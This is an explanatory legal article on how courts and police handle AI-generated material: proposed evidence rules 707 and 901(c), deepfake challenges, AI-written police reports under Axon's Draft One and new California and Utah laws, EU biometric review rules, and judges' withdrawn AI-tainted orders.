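### Authentication and reliability

Authentication is proof that an item is what its proponent claims, for example that a video is a shop camera's recording from the night of a robbery. Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find the item genuine. Testimony from a witness who recognizes the place and the people is usually enough.

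A method is reliable if it tends to give correct answers. A printout can be authentic and still worthless if it really came from the program but the program is often wrong. Rule 702 sets the reliability test for expert testimony. A party that calls an expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and reflects a reliable application of them to the case. The judge decides all this before the jury hears the opinion.

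If an expert uses an AI tool to reach an opinion, Rule 702 also covers the tool. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the federal panel of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to these rules, is concerned about AI output offered without an expert. A party might offer the output with a written certificate under Rule 902(13), which lets some computer records in without a live witness, or through a lay witness, such as someone who "pressed the button" on a facial-recognition system but does not know how it works. Rule 702 does not clearly apply in either situation.

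Other rules do not fill the gap. Rule 901(b)(9) refers to evidence that a process "produces an accurate result", but that evidence only has to meet the low standard for authentication. The hearsay rule restricts statements made outside court because the other side cannot question the speaker. The committee thinks it probably doesn't apply to a program's output, since nobody could question a program anyway.

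### Proposed Rule 707

In May 2025, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* recommended publishing a new Rule 707 for comment. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a Texas Law Review article, reproduces the text. The proposed rule covered "machine-generated evidence" that a party offered without an expert and that "would be subject to Rule 702 if testified to by a witness". The judge could admit such evidence only if it met Rule 702's four requirements. The rule exempted the output of "simple scientific instruments".

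To apply this rule, a judge imagines a person giving the program's answer as their own opinion. If that person would have to qualify as an expert, the program's answer has to meet the expert standard. A copy of an email would not trigger the rule, because anyone can produce one. The rule would apply to a program's conclusion that the same person wrote two anonymous emails, because a human would normally need expertise to conclude that from the writing style.

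Of the 59 written comments submitted by the February 2026 deadline, only three supported the draft without reservation, while 27 supported it with revisions and 27 opposed it. Bloomberg Law's *Draft Courts Rule on AI-Created Evidence Draws Lawyers' Scrutiny* (2026) described skeptical lawyers at a January hearing with five witnesses. Many commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad because it could cover faxes, emails and data copied from phones. Others found the exception for simple instruments vague, or wanted the rule to require advance notice to the other side.

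Some wanted a standard separate from Rule 702. Written testimony to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) objected that readers would have to translate "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" into terms that fit models and algorithms. The committee's reporter (its legal drafter), the Fordham law professor Daniel Capra, recommended against a separate standard because parties often present AI output through an expert, and the same testimony would then have to satisfy two different tests. But he accepted that the rule could set out Rule 702's four requirements in full instead of referring to them.

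The committee revised the draft at its meeting on May 7, 2026. The new version applies to "a product of artificial intelligence". It defines artificial intelligence, in wording from a 2020 statute, as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans have set. It drops the exception for simple instruments and exempts facts that a judge can accept without proof, as judges already do with distances from Google Maps. It also requires reasonable notice to the other side.

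The redraft's main change is that the proponent must "ordinarily" provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In "exceptional circumstances", the judge may accept other proof. The committee's draft note to the rule gives convincing validation tests and objective studies showing a low error rate as examples.

The note also says that if nobody can explain a system's results, a judge should usually find that the proponent has not shown the system to be reliable. The December 2025 edition of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) allowed a proponent to overcome this by showing how the system was trained and that it rarely made mistakes. The May 2026 note keeps that option, but the proponent must now explain the training "through an expert".

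### A facial-recognition match under both texts

Suppose a camera records a robbery at night. A police officer uploads a blurred still to a facial-recognition program, which returns the defendant's driving-license photograph as the closest match. At trial, the prosecutor calls the officer, who can describe uploading the image and reading the result but does not know how the program compares faces.

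Under the current rules, the judge might admit the match without examining the program's reliability. The officer's account shows that the result is authentic, and Rule 702 doesn't clearly apply because she offers no expert opinion of her own. A careful judge could still demand more evidence that the program is reliable, but no rule plainly requires it.

The 2025 text would have required the prosecutor to offer more than the officer's testimony. The match is machine-generated, no expert witness is presenting it, and a person who compared the two faces by a technical method would need to meet Rule 702. The prosecutor would therefore have had to prove that the method is reliable and worked reliably on this image. But the 2025 text did not specify what kind of proof was needed, so the prosecutor could have given the judge test results and, if the judge found them convincing, called only the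 officer at trial.

Under the May 2026 redraft, the prosecutor would normally need someone who can explain the program, such as an engineer or an independent researcher who has tested it. The note says the judge should consider whether the training data represent the population involved in the case, because a program may be less accurate for groups that appear less often in its training data. The judge should also consider whether testers have validated the program in similar conditions, since good results on clear, front-facing photographs are weak evidence of how well it handles a blurred still taken at night. Other factors are whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the program, whether it keeps the records needed to reproduce the result, and whether the defense has had enough information to challenge it.

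Even then, the jury might hear only from the officer. The redraft requires an expert to establish that the evidence is admissible, which the judge decides before trial. Andrea Roth, a Berkeley law professor who has advised on the rule from the start, read "provide an expert" as allowing an affidavit instead of live testimony. The committee acknowledges in the note that the inability to cross-examine remains a concern. It suggests that judges consider telling jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.

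Unlike a lawyer checking a brief, the expert vouches that the program is usually right on images like this one, and may have no way to confirm that the man in the video is the defendant. If the police used the match only as a lead and the prosecutor never offers it at trial, neither version of Rule 707 would apply.

### Whether an expert should always be required

The committee chose this wording, which makes an exception for other proof, as the middle of three versions. One alternative would always have required an expert to establish admissibility. The other would also have required the expert at trial so that the defense could cross-examine someone, but in practice it would have merged Rule 707 into Rule 702.

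Commenters had split over the same question. Some argued that AI output should never come in without an expert foundation. The Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, opposed the 2025 draft for a related reason. It argued in *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) that the text would probably encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence. The worry is plausible because the draft described how to get AI evidence admitted without an expert, when many lawyers had assumed they would need one. The committee had already stated in its note to the draft that it did not mean to encourage parties to choose machine-generated evidence over live experts. The redraft addresses much of the worry by ordinarily requiring an expert.

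Commenters on the other side argued that unbiased tests can show that a system is reliable, and that future systems might validate themselves. A judge may well learn more from a large independent study than from an expert who has never tested the program. But a study can't show whether the program suits the image in this case, so somebody usually has to explain that. The middle version therefore seems right for now. As more AI tools get thorough independent testing, however, good studies will stop being exceptional, and judges will have to decide whether "exceptional circumstances" still covers them.

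The Department of Justice would prefer to have no Rule 707. Its representative, Elizabeth Shapiro, told the committee that the use of AI evidence without an expert was still an "anticipatory problem", and that judges could already require an expert under their general power to manage trials. She doubted that the judicial-notice exemption would work predictably, and warned that many common technologies combine AI with other software.

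Federal public defenders, who represent defendants unable to pay for a lawyer, disagreed. Nicole Owens, the federal defender for Idaho, said defenders were already seeing this kind of evidence. She gave the example of Cellebrite, whose tools copy the contents of phones. A straight copy may need no expert. If investigators then feed the messages into an AI tool to find patterns or infer relationships, the output is an opinion. Roth added that a judge could currently admit such a conclusion through a lay witness without applying Rule 702. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association also told the committee that the problem already exists, especially in criminal cases.

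The Cellebrite example also suggests that the much-debated definition of AI matters less than it seems. The same product can copy a message and identify which contacts are important. A judge can distinguish these functions by asking whether a human would need expertise to reach the same conclusion, and both versions of Rule 707 make that a condition. The definition is still useful because without it the rule might cover long-accepted instruments that involve no AI.

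### Deepfakes and draft Rule 901(c)

Rule 707 concerns evidence that everyone knows came from AI. A deepfake is AI-generated or AI-altered material that someone passes off as real, so the dispute is about authentication. Capra explained that under the present standard, a party facing a credible claim that its video is fake could call a witness who recognizes the people in it. That would be enough to send the video to the jury, even though a good fake would also show recognizable people.

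The committee's working draft of a new Rule 901(c) would require a party that calls an item a fabrication by generative AI to present "evidence sufficient to support a finding of fabrication". If the party did so, the proponent would have to persuade the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic. According to the draft note, a witness with knowledge would not ordinarily be enough at that point, because a person who was there may sincerely believe that a deepfake is genuine. If the judge admitted the item, both sides could still argue its authenticity to the jury.

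It is unclear how hard the initial showing would be. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee, suggested that a defendant might make it easily, for example with a sworn statement that he is not the person in the video. Capra replied that the judge would still have to find the statement sufficient, and that a bare claim would not be enough. If a sworn denial is always enough, prosecutors could have to prove the authenticity of any video whose subject denies being in it. But an innocent person with no access to the original file may have nothing else to offer, and so could not make the showing if a denial were never enough.

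Shapiro raised the opposite difficulty, asking how anyone could make the initial showing if deepfakes are undetectable. Capra answered that a file's history can reveal that it is fake. In September 2026, Capra proposed adding a list of eight warning signs to the note. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) summarizes the list, which includes missing metadata (the record of when and how a device made the file), inconsistent timestamps, a missing original, gaps in the record of who held the file, and the proponent's known use of generative AI tools. Brinsa notes that a person could see or hear at most two of the eight signs in the recording itself. Most of the rest depend on records that the proponent is likely to hold, so the challenger may need a court order to get them.

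The committee has held the draft back mainly because federal judges have reported so few cases. The Federal Judicial Center, the judiciary's research body, surveyed federal trial judges in January 2026. Of the 931 who responded, 15 had seen a recording or photograph challenged as a deepfake, and Brinsa reports that most had seen it only once. Among the judges who had not, 82% said they would require some initial showing before looking into such a claim, and a narrow majority thought the rules should change.

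A survey like this counts accusations that parties made in court, so it misses any fake that nobody questioned. One judge who responded described a Texas case in which an informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material that led to another person's indictment. The government later dropped that case, and the informant pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice. No judge ruled on whether the material was authentic, and nobody has established that AI produced it. State courts may also see more deepfakes than federal courts do, especially in family cases.

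Committee members who wanted to wait pointed out that judges have long experience with forgery and that offering a deepfake is already a crime. Shapiro feared that a special rule would encourage parties to raise the issue and force the government to hire experts routinely. Furman accepted that courts had handled forgeries well but thought deepfakes were different because they were very easy to make, very hard to detect and unusually persuasive to jurors. Furman's argument seems stronger and supports having a rule ready, though it doesn't show that the present rule is failing.

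Judges have already reached different results without the draft. Capra told the committee about a New York appeals court that excluded a video as a deepfake that its proponent had not adequately authenticated. A dissenting judge objected that the majority had shifted the burden of proof. A federal court in Virginia admitted a video on a witness's testimony despite a credible challenge. Capra thought the draft would change both results.

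### The October 2026 meeting

The committee decided in May not to publish either rule and to hear from outside experts first. Lawyers for Civil Justice, a group of companies and defense lawyers, wrote *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* for the discussion. It starts with whether the two rules are necessary.

The committee met in Boston on October 15. Brinsa reports that Shira Anderson, a policy lawyer at OpenAI, told the members she did not believe a scientific method for detecting AI images would exist in the future. Each company uses its own system of watermarks, hidden marks that identify AI output, so there is no universal check. Devin Norder, a product manager at Meta, said people cannot distinguish recent models' output from authentic material. The panel also included independent digital forensics specialists, among them Hany Farid of Dartmouth.

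Neither rule came close to adoption after the meeting. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project, amid concerns about burdens on litigators and how to define AI. Both rules remain drafts as of December 2026. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had calculated that Rule 707 was more than three years from taking effect in any form. If the committee published both drafts in August 2027, the rules would normally take effect in December 2029.

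A new study supports Norder's statement and casts doubt on part of the committee's plan. Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) reproduces its summary. Three researchers at Florida State University asked 1,783 adults, including judges and lawyers, to classify 28 images, videos, audio clips and passages of text as authentic or AI-generated. Overall, they did slightly worse than chance. They were too ready to accept synthetic images and audio as authentic and to dismiss genuine video and text as fake. Legal training did not help, and people were most confident about the type of material they judged worst.

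Capra had argued that trial judges would make better gatekeepers than jurors because they gain experience from seeing many cases. The study suggests that experience of looking at exhibits may not help much. But in a real hearing a judge would also have the file's history, testimony and perhaps a forensic report, so the results do not show that judges would decide wrongly under Rule 901(c).

The researchers propose making the inquiry easier to start by requiring an opponent to show only a "specific, articulable basis" for believing that AI had generated or materially altered an item. The proponent would then have to prove the item authentic. Judges would routinely consider technical screening, the file's origin and expert help, without treating any single tool as decisive. This would help parties who lack access to the original file, but it would lead to more of the disputes that the Justice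 Department fears.

The tendency to dismiss genuine video matters too, because a lawyer can exploit it without offering any evidence. The committee's draft note relies on judges' existing powers to stop this. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), for example, a federal judge in New York set aside a judgment for the defense after its lawyer told the jury, without basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured".

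### Enhanced video and the lawyer's duty to check

Some AI-modified recordings involve no deception. In *Washington v. Puloka* (2024), a murder case in the state court in Seattle, Joshua Puloka claimed self-defense in a shooting outside a bar that killed three people. The defense openly offered an AI-enhanced version of a bystander's phone video. The original was blurred and low in resolution, and a videographer working for the defense had used AI software to sharpen it.

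Judge Leroy McCullough excluded the enhanced version on March 29, 2024. Washington's courts admit a new scientific method only if the relevant experts generally accept it, and forensic video analysts had not accepted this one. The prosecution's analyst testified that the software had added and changed material. McCullough also found that the video could confuse the jury and lead to a trial within the trial about how the software worked. The ruling concerned only the enhanced version and, as a trial court decision, does not bind other judges.

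The defense had a videographer to vouch for the video, but this was not much use because the videographer could not separate what the camera had recorded from what the software had added. The videographer knew how to use the software but not what material its developer had trained it on. Rule 707 would not have applied, because the defense offered the video through an expert, and Rule 901(c) would have been irrelevant, because nobody was hiding the enhancement. A federal court would have decided the matter under Rule 702.

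All these rules take effect once someone offers the evidence in court, but Louisiana has placed a duty on lawyers before then. Act 250 of 2025, in force since August 1 of that year, amended Article 371 of the state's Code of Civil Procedure, which governs lawyers' conduct in court. A lawyer must use "reasonable diligence" to verify that evidence is authentic before offering it. A lawyer breaches the article by offering false or artificially manipulated evidence without disclosing that it is false or manipulated, if the lawyer knew this or would have known it with reasonable diligence.

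The article already prohibited lawyers from knowingly producing false evidence, and the amendment extends the prohibition to lawyers who do so carelessly. If a client brings in a recording of a threatening phone call and something about it seems wrong, the lawyer can no longer just take the client's word that it is real. Reasonable diligence would probably include asking for the original file, finding out who made the recording and on what device, and comparing its date with other records. The statute doesn't require a forensic examination of every photograph, but watching a suspicious video closely is a weak check because people are bad at spotting fakes.

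Louisiana's approach avoids one difficulty with Rule 901(c) because the duty falls on the side that has the file and applies before anyone objects. Its weakness is that a lawyer's breach does not by itself settle whether the evidence is admissible, so the judge still has to decide that under the ordinary rules of evidence.

### Witness statements in England and New South Wales

In English civil trials, a witness usually gives their main evidence in a written statement, which they confirm in court before the other side cross-examines them. Lawyers normally help draft it. If a chatbot polishes the draft and removes a doubt the witness expressed, the witness may well sign the better-sounding version.

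In February 2026, the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure in England and Wales, published proposals for consultation on AI in court documents. The proposals would keep generative AI out of the substance of trial witness statements. Each statement would include a declaration that nobody had used AI to generate its content, including by strengthening, diluting or rephrasing what the witness said. Experts could use AI but would have to identify and explain any use beyond administrative tasks such as transcription. Advocacy documents, such as lawyers' written arguments before a hearing, would need no special declaration if a named lawyer takes professional responsibility for them.

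These were consultation proposals, and they bind nobody until the bodies that make court rules and practice directions adopt them. Lawyers should check for a final report from the council before relying on the wording.

The Supreme Court of New South Wales, in Australia, already has a stricter rule, Practice Note SC Gen 23, which took effect on February 3, 2025. Lawyers and witnesses may not use generative AI to produce the content of affidavits, witness statements or character references, and these documents must state that it was not used to do so. The ban covers rephrasing, but the court's definition of generative AI excludes software that only corrects spelling or grammar, or transcribes speech.

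An expert in New South Wales needs the court's permission before using generative AI to draft any part of a report, whereas the English proposals would only require an expert to explain the use afterwards. Whoever writes submissions in New South Wales must also verify in the document that the cited authorities exist, are accurate and are relevant to the case, and may not rely solely on another generative AI tool to check them. The English proposals would not require an equivalent statement in advocacy documents.

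Both approaches treat a witness's words differently from a lawyer's argument. A lawyer who uses AI can still check the argument against published law, but a fluent draft of a witness statement may influence the witness's memory before the witness has finished checking it. A ban on AI drafting is therefore easier to justify for witness statements than for briefs. But the ban is hard to enforce, because a statement rephrased by a chatbot may look much like one tidied up by a lawyer. Cross-examination offers some protection, since a witness who can't explain a phrase in their own statement may have to admit that it came from somewhere else.

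## What must police officers and judges check when they use AI themselves?

England's proposals and the New South Wales rule try to stop AI from supplying a witness's words, but in many American police departments, software writes the first account of what an officer saw and heard, and the officer corrects it. Some judges now receive drafts that AI helped to write, and an order can bind people as soon as the court files it.

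### How Draft One turns audio into a report

The best-known product for police is Draft One, made by Axon, which also makes Tasers and many of the body cameras that American officers wear. Draft One uses only the audio from body-camera recordings. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), the audio uploads when the officer stops recording, software transcribes it, and the officer can request a draft five minutes later. The officer selects the recordings, enters the type of incident, the level of any charge and whether there was an arrest, and chooses a length of roughly 200 to 800 words. The software suggests details that the transcript may lack, and the officer can add them by typing or speaking. A language model then writes the narrative, normally in the first person.

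The draft contains a bracketed prompt marked INSERT wherever the audio doesn't supply a fact. The software blocks submission until the officer has dealt with every prompt, although deleting a prompt is enough to get past it. The officer also has to check the name and date the software filled in, and add whatever nobody said aloud.

Finally, the officer types their name under a statement that they used Draft One, have reviewed the report in detail, believe it to be "an accurate representation of my recollection of the reported events", and are willing to testify to it. Departments can change this default wording. If a department keeps its reports in another company's system, an officer can copy up to half of a draft, 250 characters at a time, before the software prompts them to sign.

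Some errors start in the transcript. Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026) recounts that a draft report in Heber City, Utah, described an officer turning into a frog because the camera had picked up the film *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background. Any reader would notice that error, but a wrong surname or a missing "not" is easier to miss because it looks like ordinary text.

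Other errors come from interpretation. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, raises the possibility that a suspect keeps murmuring "yeah" to show that they are listening. A draft might report this as agreement, or even as a confession.

If a suspect silently drops a bag, the transcript won't show it. Axon advises officers to describe events aloud as they happen, which fills some of these gaps. But if an officer calls out "he's reaching for something" and is mistaken, the draft may present the mistake as an observed fact.

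An officer needs to check the draft against the recording and their own memory. The transcript is the easiest thing to check against because the software displays it beside the draft, but it is a poor check on mishearings because any in the transcript carry over to the draft. When a department creates a new user role in Axon's system, the default settings let people in that role use Draft One and read transcripts, but they can't watch the video unless an administrator grants permission. Departments can also let officers generate drafts from colleagues' recordings, but an officer who wasn't present can't honestly sign the default statement about their own recollection.

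### The optional safeguards

Axon's Draft One has three main settings meant to make officers read and edit its drafts. One plants absurd sentences in the draft, such as a mention of a spy network of highly trained squirrels, and blocks submission until the officer removes them. Another requires or recommends that the officer change 10% to 40% of the words. The third blocks drafts for chosen types of incident, which are felonies and incidents with an arrest unless the department changes the default.

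These settings make it harder to submit a draft unread, but they are weak evidence that anyone checked the facts. An officer can notice an obvious error, such as a squirrel in the draft, without checking whether "yeah" meant yes. Moving words counts towards the required changes, so an officer can get closer to the threshold by reordering sentences without correcting anything. An officer blocked by incident type can enter a different type and try again, though the log will record this.

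Departments can also leave the safeguards off. According to Marketplace's *Police depts. are quietly disabling AI report safeguards* (2025), the journalist Tekendra Parmar found from government documents that some had done so and that many departments testing Draft One did not disclose their use of it. Some editing also happens outside Axon's software. A spokesman for the police in Aurora, Colorado, told Westword that officers typically paste the draft into a Word document, revise it there and then transfer it to the department's records system.

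### California's SB 524

California Penal Code section 13663 requires every state and local law enforcement agency to have a policy covering reports that AI wrote "either fully or partially". The governor signed the law, SB 524, on October 10, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

The policy must require the report to identify each AI program used and prominently state: "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." Summaries of the law often describe this as a notice on every page, as does an order from the San Diego Police Department (2025), but the statute also allows the notice to appear "within the body of the text".

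The officer who prepared the report must also sign it, on paper or electronically, to verify that they reviewed the contents and that the facts are "true and correct". Axon's default statement requires less, since the officer states only a belief that the report matches their recollection. A California department therefore needs to change the default wording or get the statutory signature on the finished report.

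The agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the official report. The statute defines that draft as the initial narrative "produced solely by artificial intelligence", so the agency need not keep intermediate versions that the officer edited. No draft counts as the officer's own statement under the statute. A defense lawyer can presumably still ask why the officer changed or kept a sentence, but would struggle to present the software's wording as the officer's earlier claim.

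The audit trail must be kept for the same length of time and identify at least who used AI and any video or audio the report was based on. It doesn't have to record the edits. While considering the bill, the California Legislature (2025) narrowed the audit requirement and added the provision on officers' statements. The state's public defenders' association sponsored the bill. Police groups objected to the paperwork, though the head of one told the broadcaster KQED that the amendments had improved the bill, according to Gov1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing*.

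The last provisions bar the vendor from selling, sharing or otherwise using an agency's information except for the agency's own purposes or under a court order. The vendor may still use the information to fix faults, reduce bias and improve accuracy.

The section is less clear about other tools. It "applies to" systems that draft reports from camera recordings or an officer's dictation. An officer who types rough notes into a general chatbot is arguably using neither kind of system, although the broad definition of AI just before those words would cover the chatbot. The law does not cover federal agents. In November 2025, a federal judge in Chicago noted that body-camera footage showed an immigration agent asking ChatGPT to write a report narrative from a short description and some images.

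The section also does not set a penalty or make a report inadmissible if the agency has lost the draft. A defendant would have to ask for a remedy under the ordinary rules on disclosure and evidence.

### Utah's shorter law

Utah had acted first with *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (Utah Legislature, 2025), which took effect on May 7, 2025. It requires agencies to adopt a policy stating which generative AI tools employees may use and for what purposes. A report containing AI-generated content must include a disclaimer, and its author must certify that they "read and reviewed" it for accuracy.

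Utah's certificate confirms only that a review took place, while California's signature also covers the result of the review. Utah's law is broader in that it covers every kind of law enforcement record and any generative tool, including a chatbot, but it doesn't require agencies to keep the AI draft or an audit trail.

In 2026, the sponsor of the Utah law tried to make agencies' use of optional safeguards public. Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) would have required agencies to publish which settings each tool offered and whether the agency required each setting, left it unused or let employees switch it off. The Senate passed the bill 28 to 0, but FastDemocracy's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) shows that the House returned it on March 6 without passing it.

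### What a saved first draft reveals

Suppose a report states that a man agreed he had been in a shop when a window broke, but on the recording he says "yeah" while the officer is still talking. If the sentence is also in the AI draft, the software misread the exchange and the officer's review didn't correct it. If it isn't in the draft, the officer added it. If the officer had instead removed the sentence from the final report, the draft would show that the review had caught the error. Without the draft, a defense lawyer can show that the report is wrong but must rely on the officer's account of how the error got there.

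A short, accurate draft may need no changes, so a report that matches its draft does not prove that the officer skipped the review. Hundreds of matching reports from one officer, with the same mishearings left in, would be much stronger evidence.

When EFF investigated in July 2025, nobody could make this comparison because Draft One didn't save its original text, which disappeared when the officer closed the window. The logs recorded that an officer had requested a draft and signed the acknowledgement, but not what either version contained. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF they couldn't even list the reports written with Draft One. The Palm Beach County sheriff's office in Florida found more than 3,000 from about four months by searching for a disclosure that each one contained.

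Axon deliberately designed its product not to save AI drafts. Its senior product manager for generative AI said at a public discussion that the company wanted to avoid "disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Another Axon manager argued that an officer using a word processor doesn't have to save every draft either. That accurately describes police practice, but EFF persuasively objects that an AI draft, unlike text an officer types and deletes, comes from an outside company's system. If the drafts aren't saved, nobody can measure how often that system is wrong.

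Axon has since changed Draft One. It says it added a draft-retention feature in December 2025 and links the feature to new legislation. Departments can also now run a report on every user's Draft One activity over a chosen period, an option EFF could not find in the earlier documentation.

The new feature doesn't guarantee compliance. Retention is off by default, so a California department that hasn't switched it on must save the drafts some other way. Another setting deletes a draft along with the recordings it was based on, which would break California's rule if the department keeps the report longer than the recordings. Axon warns departments against using that setting in such cases.

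Even with the right settings, the system doesn't store what an officer typed or dictated before the draft was ready. It records only that the officer added something, so a false detail in the saved draft could have come from the software or from the officer's notes. An officer can also ask for a shorter or longer version before inserting one, and the guide doesn't make clear whether the system keeps the first version.

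Legal exemptions limit how much transparency the saved drafts provide. EFF lists California among the places where these exemptions keep police reports from the public, so mainly prosecutors, defendants with a pending case, and the agencies themselves can compare the drafts with the final reports.

Evidence on compliance in 2026 is thin and consists mostly of policies and promises. According to San Diego's order to its officers, the department needs a policy whether or not it has any AI programs. Gov1 reported that Fresno police said their system already produced disclosures and audit trails and needed only a minor change to put the notice on every page. Axon promised to comply. None of this shows whether officers check their drafts, or whether a department could produce a draft from the spring if a judge asked for it.

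Prosecutors can impose a stricter rule without legislation. The prosecutor's office for King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, told police that it would not accept narratives produced with AI assistance.

### Whether the tools save officers time

Police departments buy these tools to reduce paperwork, but reviewing the output properly also takes time. Axon has advertised a testimonial from Fort Collins, Colorado, that its Draft One tool cut report-writing time by 82%. The criminologist Ian Adams, a former police officer, told Proof News that the number was "flimsy" because it came from officers' own estimates.

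Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024), in *No man's hand*, tested the claim in a randomized trial with 85 patrol officers at a medium-sized department in Manchester, New Hampshire, where Barter was a lieutenant. Some officers had Draft One and others did not. Using records of when each officer started and filed a report, the researchers found that the tool did not make report writing faster.

Experience elsewhere fits that result. The police in Anchorage, Alaska, tried Draft One for three months and decided not to keep it. Their deputy chief said the time officers spent reviewing drafts had reduced the savings, according to Techdirt's *Anchorage Police Department*. In England, the police in Hertfordshire piloted a different tool, which turned video interviews with domestic abuse victims into witness statements. The Open University's *Findings from an evaluation of the pilot application of AI*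 reports hallucinations and statements that were harder to read than officers' own. The tool added 18.5 minutes per incident, according to figures Adams gave the ACLU.

The favorable figures come mostly from officers themselves. A sergeant in Heber City says AI saves him six to eight hours a week. In *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025), users of another drafting system reported saving an average of about 22 minutes per report, or 42% of the usual time. These officers may be right about their own work, since the systems and the reports differ. Draft One has also changed since the 2024 trial, so the current version might do better.

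Newer products still make basic mistakes. Emails that Forbes obtained in July 2026 show officers in Lafayette complaining about Form One, an Axon tool that fills in the boxes on police forms. One officer wrote that, because of the errors, a 30-second form now took three minutes. Axon replied that Lafayette had early access to an unfinished product.

Even a large time saving would not show that officers were checking their drafts properly. In a study that measures only time, an officer who files a draft in two minutes will look more productive than one who spends fifteen minutes checking it against the video.

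Supervisors usually approve a report before it becomes final, but they seem to add little protection against AI errors in particular. Adams et al. had 92 experienced police supervisors rate 80 reports without knowing which ones AI had helped to write. The supervisors rated the AI-assisted reports lower on accuracy but approved them at the same rate as the others, about 22%. The ratings measure how accurate a report seemed, not how closely it matched the events. The supervisors' doubts did not change their decisions, so the ACLU's conclusion that experienced managers are not fooled is too generous.

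### Two people for a biometric match in the EU

Police also act on AI output that isn't text, such as a facial-recognition match that leads to an arrest long before any trial. Under Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act, nobody may take an action or decision based on a match from a remote biometric identification system unless at least two people have separately verified and confirmed it. Each must have the necessary competence, training and authority.

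The rule applies to systems that identify a person by comparing them with a database, but not to systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as passport gates. Under the preamble to the Act, the two reviewers may come from the same organization, and one of them may be the person operating the system. Automatic records of the two checks in the system's logs could be enough.

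Under a wide exception, EU or national lawmakers can remove the two-person requirement in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. Protection in these areas, where a wrong match can do the most harm, will therefore depend heavily on national legislation. The requirement was originally due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU technology law, moves the date to December 2, 2027.

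Separate review matters because two people who each compare the photographs before learning the other's view are more likely to catch a mistake. If the second reviewer sees only the two photographs and the first reviewer's approval, the second check may add little. Even when they work separately, both reviewers can be misled by a stranger who closely resembles the suspect.

### The orders that Judges Neals and Wingate withdrew

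Two American federal judges had to withdraw rulings within days of each other in July 2025. On June 30, Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey refused to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. A lawyer for the company then wrote to the court, listing quotations that did not appear in the cited decisions and cases whose outcomes the opinion had misstated. Neals withdrew the opinion on July 23. By then, lawyers in a similar lawsuit had cited it to support their case.

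Judge Henry Wingate, in Mississippi, issued an order on July 20 that temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programs in public education. The order named parties who had nothing to do with the lawsuit, misquoted the law, and relied on declarations from people who had not made any in the case. After the state attorney general's office asked for clarification, Wingate replaced the order with a corrected one and removed the original from the public docket. He attributed the mistakes to clerical error.

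Neither judge publicly mentioned AI until October, after Senator Charles Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked them both about it. Neals wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission or telling anyone, contrary to a chambers policy that Neals had given staff orally. Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a drafting aid to pull together information from the docket. Each judge said a draft had gone out before the usual review.

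Neals put in writing the ban on using generative AI for legal research and drafting, and applied it to all clerks and interns. Wingate required a second law clerk to review every draft independently before it reached him. He also required printed copies of all cited cases to be attached to the final draft.

Neals's change applies to how staff produce a draft, and it works only if they follow it or admit that they haven't. Wingate's change would catch errors from any source, but the printed cases address only part of what went wrong in Mississippi. The worst mistakes there concerned the parties and the evidence, so the second clerk would also have to compare the draft with the case file. Because both chambers already had a review process that somebody skipped, another layer will help only if staff cannot file an order until the review is complete.

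### What courts tell their judges and staff

On July 31, 2025, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, the judiciary's central agency, circulated interim guidance on AI to federal judges from a task force of judges and officials. The guidance permits the use of AI but cautions against delegating core judicial functions to it, such as deciding cases. Users should independently verify all AI output, remain accountable for the work, and consider whether to disclose the use. The guidance encourages each court to write its own policy, so it does not specify who must open the cited cases or when.

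New York's interim AI policy binds every judge and court employee in the state system and discourages the use of general-purpose AI tools for legal writing and research. Williams reports that a court advisory committee, reconciling the policy with the rules of judicial conduct, concluded that a judge may delegate drafting to AI but not judgment. Judges should independently verify the output before relying on it.

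Drafting is hard to separate from judgment in practice. A judge who has decided to deny a motion, and has settled on the reasons, can ask an approved tool to put them into clear paragraphs. But if the judge gives the tool both sides' briefs and asks for a reasoned ruling, the software selects the arguments the ruling relies on, even if the judge later agrees with every sentence. It is safest for the judge to record the result and the main reasons before using the tool, then check the draft against that record.

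New York's court technology division decides which tools judges and staff may use, but its approval means only that a product is technically safe, not that it performs well at a task such as summarizing a trial record. Judges must assess that themselves. The policy treats translation and transcription as less sensitive than drafting, but they can affect a case just as much if a clerk relies on a mistranslated answer. Training is mandatory for the whole workforce.

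Since September 2025, California's court rules have required any court that allows generative AI to adopt a policy under which staff, and judges doing administrative work, take reasonable steps to verify the output and correct errors. For judges' work on cases, the most consequential use, a separate standard makes similar precautions only a recommendation. In England, official guidance makes judges personally responsible for anything produced in their name and advises against using AI for legal research.

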